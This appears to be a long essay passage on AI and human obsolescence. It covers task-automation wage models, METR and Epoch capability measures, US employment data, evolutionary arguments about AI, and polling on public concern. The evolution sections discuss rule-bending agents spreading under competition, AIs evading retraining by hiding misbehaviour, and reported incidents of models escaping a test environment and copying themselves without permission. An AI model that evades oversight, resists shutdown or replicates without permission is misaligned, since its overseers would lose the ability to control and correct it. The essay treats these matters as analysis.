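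The example also keeps her rent and food at $600 a week. If machines make nearly everything, much of what she buys will get cheaper, and a low wage may buy more than it does now. Housing, food and heating are the worrying exceptions, because they require land and energy, which data centres also need.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how a whole economy would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They break work down into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do only the tasks below a certain threshold, which rises over time. People can do every task, and in the simplest version of the model, people and machines are equally productive at the tasks both can do. The tasks are complements,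 so more of one is not much use without more of the others.

Because the tasks are so small, new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, typing it, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before chatbots. Most Americans now work in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940, but new jobs will protect people only if they include something machines can't do.

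In this model, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. While people are scarce compared with machines, automating a task frees them for work that only they can do, and each hour of it becomes more valuable. Eventually so few human-only tasks are left that people have to compete with machines again, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. If *K* is the supply of machines and *L* the supply of labour, this happens once the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*).

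Wages can switch from rising to falling very suddenly. In one of their examples, machines are ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They start to fall when that share reaches about 83 per cent, and by the time it reaches about 91 per cent they have hit their lowest point, having lost roughly 85 per cent of their value. Workers in that economy would be earning more than ever shortly before the collapse, so high wages would not mean that their pay was secure.

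Adding machines makes the tasks that people still do more valuable, so wages depend on whether society builds machines faster than it automates tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for these two rates.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise for ever, while output grows about 2 per cent a year |
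| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, but wages stay at their new low level. Labour's share of income starts at 66 per cent and shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, whereas under business as usual it declines only a little. In the bout of automation, wages eventually recover because society builds enough machines to make workers scarce again, but workers wait nine years for a pay rise.

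Two extensions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also speeds up research, both people and machines become more productive, so wages can rise. If production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, the outlook is much worse. Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of the economy's income in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after twenty-five, even though there was always work that only people could do.

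I think the assumption about the hardest tasks matters more than the choice between five and twenty years. Korinek and Suh justify a limit on task complexity by pointing out that human brains are finite, which is hard to dispute. The business-as-usual scenario requires either an endless supply of tasks that people can do and machines can't, or a society that deliberately reserves some tasks for people.

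### Restrepo's economy of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI arrives and examines where the economy would eventually settle. His two main assumptions are that machines can do every kind of useful work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets. He discloses that he has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

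Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for the economy to grow, and he suggests energy, food, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

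This is compatible with Ricardo's theory, although the theory might seem to imply that AGI would specialise in some bottlenecks and leave the rest to people. The supply of computing keeps growing, but the supply of people doesn't. If only people produced food, for instance, the economy would have ever more of everything else but the same amount of food, and food would become so valuable that it paid to automate farming. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise completely. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge one often makes both goods and sets their relative price.

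Once machines do all the bottleneck work, computing also sets the price of labour. A worker earns *A* × *α* an hour, where *α* is the computing needed to replace an hour of her work and *A* is what a unit of computing adds to output. In the clinic, *α* was a third of an hour of the AI's time and *A* was $120, so the wage was $40. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this, because firms would automate the work if it paid more.

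Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. If all human work were equivalent to one unit of computing and machines supplied another unit, people would earn half of all income. If machines supplied 99 units, people would earn 1 per cent, even if their wages hadn't changed.

Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the computers together matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, so computing was far from abundant. He also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. The comparison with brains is crude, because a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

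But Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, workers could form a zone without AGI, go on producing as they used to, and earn their old wages.

This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that had no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, with technology otherwise unchanged, wages after the collapse are exactly what they would be if no task had ever been automated. Both results would hold if wages rose a long way as automation spread and then lost most of that gain, though the fall could still leave people unable to pay their mortgages.

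Farmers in the zone without AGI would also have to outbid data centres for land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help to expand their supply, and that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, because people own the land as well as their labour. But not everyone owns land, and a higher total would not help a tenant whose wage fell while her landlord's income rose.

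Wages on the way to this future depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If the limit is knowing how to automate, firms can automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and workers may lose much of their pay at once. The last workers whose skills machines cannot copy may be very well paid until those skills are automated too.

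### Work people want a person to do

Restrepo doubts that the human touch would protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked empathy, and he thinks enough computing could make up for whatever a machine lacks. His argument is persuasive for doctors, because parents mainly want the child to recover, but less so where people value having a human involved. People still watch human chess champions, though programs have beaten the best players for decades, and few would send a machine to comfort a friend at a funeral.

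In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero only if some finite amount of computing can replace every kind of human work. If rich people would always pay more for a human singer, however good the machines were, singers' wages could rise along with the economy. Restrepo mentions live performance and hospitality as work people might keep, but in his model wages for that work would not rise.

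Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". The term fits judges a little less well, since people may have good reasons to want someone they can hold responsible. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But there would have to be a lot of them, and judges and priests are a tiny share of the workforce. Most people who work in warehouses and offices do things that their customers would happily let a machine do. Something similar happened to horses. Many of those left in rich countries are kept for riding and racing, and there are far fewer than in 1901.

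### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to the owners of computing, whether people can live well depends mainly on who the owners are. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers earn $60 of it. Output then grows tenfold, to $1,000, but workers' share falls to 5 per cent, or $50, and owners receive $950. A 10 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise $95, more than the $60 workers used to earn. People in that country could be economically obsolete and still be richer than they were before the growth.

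Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. Either would take only a small share of the economy, but the owners would have to pay, and people who have lost their bargaining power at work may find it harder to make them. People could also buy shares while they still have wages. Ordinary savers could not easily do that while the leading AI companies were private, but Anthropic has recently gone public. Even so, buying shares does little for workers who have no money to invest.

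### What AI can do at work in late 2026

These models describe what would happen if machines could do everything, which machines still can't. The best-known measure of how close they are comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. An AI model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

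In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a horizon of one hour would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under four years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure.

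The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 hours to 23. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

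METR also tested work that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises other people's extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to equate a time horizon of eight hours with a day of ordinary office work.

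METR's results make it much harder to believe that AI can't do software work. They can't show that engineers are about to become obsolete, because an employer needs a success rate far above 50% and also has to compare the cost of computing with an engineer's salary.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran tests closer to an ordinary job by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against the standard Epoch expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard.

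These tasks require models to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do, whereas benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. The test grew out of Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job as a senior researcher at Epoch. AI failed all of his tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

A score of 65 per cent does not mean that Epoch could do without 65 per cent of its staff because, as Narayanan argues, someone still has to check the work and may need to know the whole job to do so. The test covers one small organisation, whose employees have an obvious interest in how strict the standard is. Failures in 2026 are also weak evidence about what AI will be able to do by the end of the decade.

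### Jobs so far

So far, most US businesses say AI has not changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 per cent of businesses reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. But only about 18 per cent of businesses were using AI at the time. If all the businesses that reported a change were users, roughly a quarter of users had seen one.

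The clearest warning concerns young workers. In the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was steady or rising where they use it to help with tasks, as we would expect from the task model.

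Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This held even when the count included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant adds to the gap in exposed occupations but is not unemployed. Her work still has economic value, though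 she may be earning much less than she hoped.

All of this evidence comes from the United States. The comparison with less exposed work matters because young people can get fewer jobs for reasons other than AI. If they were also getting fewer jobs in work that AI barely affects, something else, perhaps a weak economy, would explain at least part of the decline.

None of these studies could detect full economic obsolescence in advance, because they compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and full obsolescence would leave workers with no other job to go to. Good figures today don't prove that workers are safe either, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model are near their highest just before they collapse.

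Pay would be a better warning sign than the number of jobs. If cheap computing were already holding wages down, people in exposed jobs should be earning less for the same work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that firms had adjusted how many people they hired but not what they paid. But employers are usually slow to cut current employees' pay, so lower pay might appear first in offers to new recruits.

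## Whether natural selection favours machines over people

Evolutionary arguments about AI concern which machines firms will build and keep, whereas economic models cover what people could earn beside machines that firms have already built. If the AI systems that spread fastest are the ones that need people least, people could become obsolete even though nobody wanted that. Samuel Butler sketched this idea in 1863, and biologists have since worked out when natural selection applies to things that aren't alive.

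### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection happens in any population, with or without DNA, that meets three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members must differ from one another, later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some kinds must leave more successors because of how they differ. If dark beetles escape birds more often than pale ones and have dark young, the population gets darker.

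AI systems meet all three, at least loosely. Rival companies offer many models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. New models inherit code, data and training methods from older ones. Firms run more copies of the models that do well and retire the rest. Inheritance requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, so AI can meet this condition even though engineers make the new models. Simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* suggest that selection can act even on things that never reproduce.

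Meeting the conditions for natural selection doesn't by itself make a technology a threat to people. Web browsers meet them too, as Dan Hendrycks observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Chrome spread because people liked its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same technology as Chrome. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI is different because AI agents can act on their own and may eventually manage without people.

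### Why competition might select for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs has more cubs himself, because the dead cubs' mother is ready to mate again sooner, so the behaviour can spread even if the lion doesn't understand why.

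Animals also evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that AIs would evolve to help people. Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes. Biologists' rule is that a gene for helping spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is a half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks thinks AIs are far too different from people for this rule to favour helping us. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but he expects people to have little to offer an AI that is better at everything. That conclusion is hasty, because a less able partner can still be worth trading with while computing is scarce.

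The second premise rests on competition between firms and between states. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable things the first one can't. Other companies then copy the rival. Hendrycks and Zvi Mowshowitz both expect competition to weaken human supervision too. An AI will also last longer if it is hard to switch off, perhaps because the firm can no longer pay its staff without it.

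A small advantage in how often agents are copied would be enough for one kind to become far more common than another. Suppose half of all AI agents bend rules when they can, and at each update firms make 11 copies of each rule-bending agent for every 10 copies of each scrupulous one. After 24 updates, about 91 per cent of agents would bend rules.

Hendrycks also notes that engineers could inspect the rules inside Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas later systems taught themselves and their makers often can't explain what they do. Companies adopted the later systems anyway because they performed better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will end up with selfish machines, because a system can be impossible to understand and still do what people ask.

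The word "selfish" makes the conclusion sound worse than it is. In a discussion of the paper, *AI and Evolution*, one commenter points out that a parent's love for a child is selfish in the evolutionary sense, because it helps spread the parent's genes, though nobody would ordinarily call it selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. That AI may be doing what its users asked. So even if both premises are true, they don't show that AIs will want to harm anyone.

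### Breeding AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders killed dogs that bit people, or refused to breed from them, and so dogs became gentle. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but when somebody does choose, the result depends on what they want.

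Boudry and Friederich call an AI domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it copies itself without supervision. AI today is domesticated by this test. Engineers at OpenAI decided what to build when they made GPT-5, so it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also borrow from one another's models and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill, as some breeders have bred dogs to fight.

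The distinction matters because engineers can change an AI between one version and the next. If they caught and retrained one in ten rule-bending agents at every update, rule-bending would slowly die out despite its advantage. If they caught only one in twenty, the share of agents that bend the rules would settle at about 45 per cent. The outcome depends on what share of the rule-benders developers can detect, and on whether they can afford to retrain them.

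Hendrycks thinks competition often prevents developers from breeding dangerous but profitable traits out of AI systems, because they may lose customers to rivals who keep those traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers have an obvious reason to avoid a dangerous airline, because their own lives are at risk, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may profit from behaviour that harms only its competitors or the public. Laws can make the company pay for that harm, as Boudry and Friederich recognise, but governments may hesitate to pass them if they fear falling behind other countries.

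In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argued in *Evolvable AI* that people who breed AI could lose control of it even if they choose carefully. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them, and fear that the first could turn into the second. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, but developers breed AI for intelligence, and people rely on being more intelligent than other animals to control them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that any imperfect control also favours whatever escapes it. Antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. Retraining would similarly leave behind the AIs best at hiding their rule-bending, so engineers who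 once caught one in ten might soon catch only one in twenty.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He also points out that companies retrain models that seem to deceive people, so deception is currently a disadvantage. His first point is the weaker one, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can write software and use other computers. A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Müller and his co-authors, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), cite research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow evolution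 outside human control to begin.

An escaped AI would evolve only if its copies differed from one another, found computers to run on and survived people's attempts to delete them, generation after generation. Software can evolve like this in a closed environment. In Tierra, a simulation in which pieces of code compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and then parasites that lived on the parasites. Boudry expects feral AIs in the outside world to be more like computer viruses, which have troubled people for decades without causing a catastrophe.

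The two sides disagree mostly about how soon AIs could go feral. Boudry, too, thinks some probably will eventually, and he would ban people from releasing AIs that copy themselves. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people set the programming tests that determine which agents have successors. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess how far a whole system of agents can evolve, as well as whether each model is capable or deceptive.

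Domestication may protect people from machines that would otherwise try to dominate them, but even perfectly tame AI could displace people if its owners preferred machines. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants to make room for sheep, a thoroughly domesticated animal that earned them more money.

### A smaller share of a larger world

Natural selection favours the kind that grows faster, because its share of the total rises even if the other kind is growing too. Suppose AI-run activity uses 1 of the world's 1,000 units of resources and grows by 20 per cent a year, while human-run activity uses the other 999 and grows by 2 per cent.

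| Year | AI-run | Human-run | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 38 | 1,484 | 97.5% |
| 43 | 2,540 | 2,341 | 48% |
| 63 | 97,369 | 3,478 | 3.4% |

AI-run activity starts at 1/999 of human-run activity, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.20/1.02 each year. The two are equal after ln 999 ÷ ln(1.20/1.02) years, which is about 43. The change is hard to notice for the first twenty years, but twenty years after the two are equal, almost all activity is AI-run.

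But human-run activity has more than doubled by year 43, and by year 63 it is about three and a half times its original size. If the population hasn't changed, people are much richer on average than when they ran nearly everything. They may be richer still if they own some of the AI-run part. So selection favouring machines doesn't by itself mean that people lose anything except their share of the activity.

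People become worse off if both sides need something scarce. Suppose the 1,000 units are acres of land, nobody can make more, and the shares change as in the table. People then have about 480 acres in year 43 and 34 in year 63. This is much closer to what happened in the Highlands, where the landlords could not make more land for the sheep. Energy could also be scarce, at least for a time. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. This is plausible in the example, because by year 63 the AI-run part is nearly a hundred times as large as the whole original economy and has probably competed with people for land or energy to reach that size. But the law could reserve land for people, as long as people could enforce it.

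People could also lose what they have through conflict. Whoever controls 97 per cent of the world's resources can probably outspend, outvote or outfight whoever controls the rest, so a shrinking share of resources can make people politically weaker even while they are getting richer. The figures are not evidence that AIs, or the people who own them, would want to use their power this way.

### Whether AIs would be our descendants

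Robin Hanson thinks evolution gives people no reason to resent being overtaken by AIs. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your and your descendants' behaviour. He argues that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now passing their laughter, friendship, law and love of liberty to AIs, which will pass them to the AIs they help to build. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that instincts to fight them are "a huge evolutionary mistake".

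This argument treats genetic and cultural inheritance as the same thing. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that spreads from person to person, such as a tune or a belief. Memes can spread at the expense of their carriers' genes. A celibate monk who teaches a thousand novices passes on a lot of culture but no DNA. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post about Hanson's essay, asks which line of descent he means. AIs would inherit our memes but compete with our DNA, so hostility to them would be a defence of our genetic lineage against a cultural one.

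Hanson could reply that culture now matters more than DNA, but hostility to AI is also part of culture. If that hostility spread until people stopped building AI, it would have succeeded by the only standard that applies in evolution, so it is hard to see why it would be an evolutionary mistake.

He also compares AI with settling space. He argues that it would be silly to keep everyone on Earth for fear that people in space will one day outnumber people on Earth, because the people in space would be our descendants. He makes an exception for anyone who expects their own descendants to be less suited to space. With AI, this exception seems to cover everyone, since AI systems will not be anyone's biological descendants.

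Hanson's broad definition causes a problem for Hendrycks. An AI that learned from human writing shares a lot of culture with people, so if culture counts as inheritance, *r* is not zero. But the AI would probably share more with other AIs, and selection might favour helping them first.

Shared ancestry is also poor protection. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a contagious facial cancer in Tasmanian devils, in which tumour cells spread from one animal to another and evolve as a separate lineage. These cells are the genetic descendants of a devil. That devil was very successful if we count only copies, but its descendants harm other devils.

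### People as part of something larger

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination, rather than on each as a separate competitor. Something like this happened early in the history of life, when two kinds of microbe joined to form the complex cell. One became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

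Selection could act on combinations of people and AI only if the combinations reproduced. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a hypothetical society that gives every child an AI derived from the ones the child's parents used. Families with more useful AIs might then have more children who survived and prospered. This would be slow, because a human generation lasts about 25 years or more, and companies would redesign the AIs many times before the children grew up.

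A business could reproduce faster. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI, copy it into new companies and recruit people to work with it. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves best, and those companies would tend to keep workers who followed the AI's instructions. Fast-food chains already do something similar with a manual, but their workers can go home, change jobs and vote, so the chains control only part of their workers' lives. The German science news service idw reports that the outcome will depend more on governments and institutions than on the technology.

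Rainey warns that people might not be in charge of the combination, even though they started it. The microbes that became mitochondria lost most of their genes and are now controlled by the cell's nucleus. People could likewise end up subordinate. They would not be economically obsolete, since the machines would still need them, but they could be as powerless as the people in Butler's future.

### What evolution favours and what is good

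Even if Hanson were right that AIs would be our descendants and that selection favours instincts to welcome them, it wouldn't follow that people ought to welcome them. He writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation, but natural selection doesn't approve of anything. It is just the process by which some things leave more copies than others. A couple who have two children when they could have raised six leave fewer copies of their genes, but that isn't a mistake unless they wanted six children.

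Natural selection has favoured many behaviours that few people admire, such as lions killing cubs. Hendrycks makes this point against Larry Page and other technologists who welcome succession by machines, because he thinks they confuse evolution with progress. He adds that uncontrolled evolution could be bad for the AIs too. Competing animals evolve ever better weapons and defences, often without becoming better off, and AIs that could suffer might suffer in a similar contest. So even someone who wants machines to succeed humanity, because machines might be happier or wiser than people, has a reason to oppose a race that rewards whichever machines spread fastest.

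The same gap between fact and value limits the case against succession. If AIs are evolutionarily fitter than people, they may be more able to take over, but that doesn't make the takeover bad. Nor does it follow that people should resist because they may have evolved to protect their own kind. To justify his alarm, Hendrycks has to add to his forecast the assumption that what happens to people matters. Almost everyone would accept that, though a successionist might deny that it matters more than what happens to the machines.

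## What explains the strength of concern

Many people already share Dan Hendrycks's concern for humanity. About half of American adults now say AI worries them more than it excites them. They may have noticed the dangers that Hendrycks and Jan Kulveit describe, or they may have habits of mind that make any large change look threatening. Psychologists have studied several such habits, but mostly in decisions about mugs, electricity bills and hypothetical inheritances rather than AI.

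### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The question list (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the wording changed slightly after the first survey, but this can't explain the rise, which came almost entirely between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. Adults under 30 grew more worried later, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026.

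In the same survey, 71 per cent expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. People worry much less about their own jobs. In the spring of 2026, 36 per cent of workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours or pay because of AI (YouGov, 2026), almost unchanged from 35 per cent in July 2023 (YouGov, 2025). In a February 2026 Gallup survey, 18 per cent thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15 per cent in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). People could be right on both counts, because if AI eliminated one job in five, there would be fewer jobs but most workers would still have theirs.

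Americans' fear of extinction from AI fell and then rose again. In April 2023, 46 per cent told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share was 36 per cent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov's later polls found 43 per cent in June 2025 and 45 per cent the following spring. AI improved throughout this period, so its abilities alone can't explain the dip. The news may have had more to do with it. The April 2023 poll came weeks after Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

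The answers also depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This is easier to agree with than YouGov's question, because something can threaten survival without ending it. The word "concerned" is ambiguous in both polls, since one person may be very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, and another because he thinks it is unlikely but terrible. Some of the worry isn't specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without saying which, 41 per cent were concerned.

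People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters put to them. Android Central (2025) reports a poll in which 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Five months later, 54 per cent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people, or already was. Unless opinion changed a lot in those months, some people would have agreed with both statements.

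Few people act as though they expect AI to kill them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 27 per cent of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. I doubt that many of the 27 per cent meant "likely" as they would if they said rain was likely.

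The YouGov survey from spring 2026 is the most useful for separating the senses of obsolescence, because it asked about many possible harms. Forty-five per cent of respondents were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, which is closest to economic obsolescence, and 57 per cent about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, which is closest to political obsolescence. Half were very concerned that human creativity and drive would diminish, and 18 per cent that AI would end the human race. Explaining public alarm as a fear of killer robots or of unemployment therefore leaves out much of it.

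The same survey makes it hard to attribute the alarm to exaggerated ideas of what AI can do. Only 34 per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and only 37 per cent thought it would be in ten years. About half expected it still to be worse than professionals at judging court cases. People can reasonably fear an AI that judges cases worse than a professional does if a government might use it anyway.

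Political loyalty now seems to matter too. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports concern among 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats in June 2025. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about AI causing extinction rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent. Since both groups use the same chatbots and are, as far as anyone knows, equally prone to fear, the gap probably comes from what politicians and the media they trust have told them. Other differences between groups are small. Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, found that demographic characteristics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern about AI.

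### Preferring what is already there

Status quo bias might account for some of the concern, if people dislike a future full of AI partly because it differs from the present. Bostrom and Ord (2006) review the evidence for this bias in *The Reversal Test*, and count a preference for the existing state of affairs as a bias only if it is inappropriate. An experiment therefore has to show both that people favour what exists and that they have no good reason to.

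William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. They asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that the money was in cash, while others read that the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Each option was much more popular when the money was already in it. In 2021 Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the original scenarios with American volunteers online. The effect appeared clearly in three, including the investment choice, but not in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

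This looks more like an error than a preference, because people don't become attached to an imaginary bond. But someone might reasonably assume that the great-uncle knew what he was doing and treat his choice as evidence.

In a better-known experiment, Jack Knetsch gave one group of students a mug and another a large Swiss chocolate bar, then offered everyone the chance to swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Since chance decided who got which, about half should have wanted to trade. When Knetsch let a third group choose between the two, they split fairly evenly. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may simply have become attached to their gifts. If so, they made no mistake, because by the time they chose, they preferred the gift they had.

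The effect also depends on who is trading and how the experiment is run. The economist John List ran a similar exchange at a market for sports memorabilia and found that experienced dealers swapped nearly half the time, while ordinary visitors seldom did. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler largely eliminated the reluctance to trade by changing the procedure, for example by making clear that chance had decided who got what. Some of Knetsch's students may have kept what they were given because they thought it rude to hand back a present.

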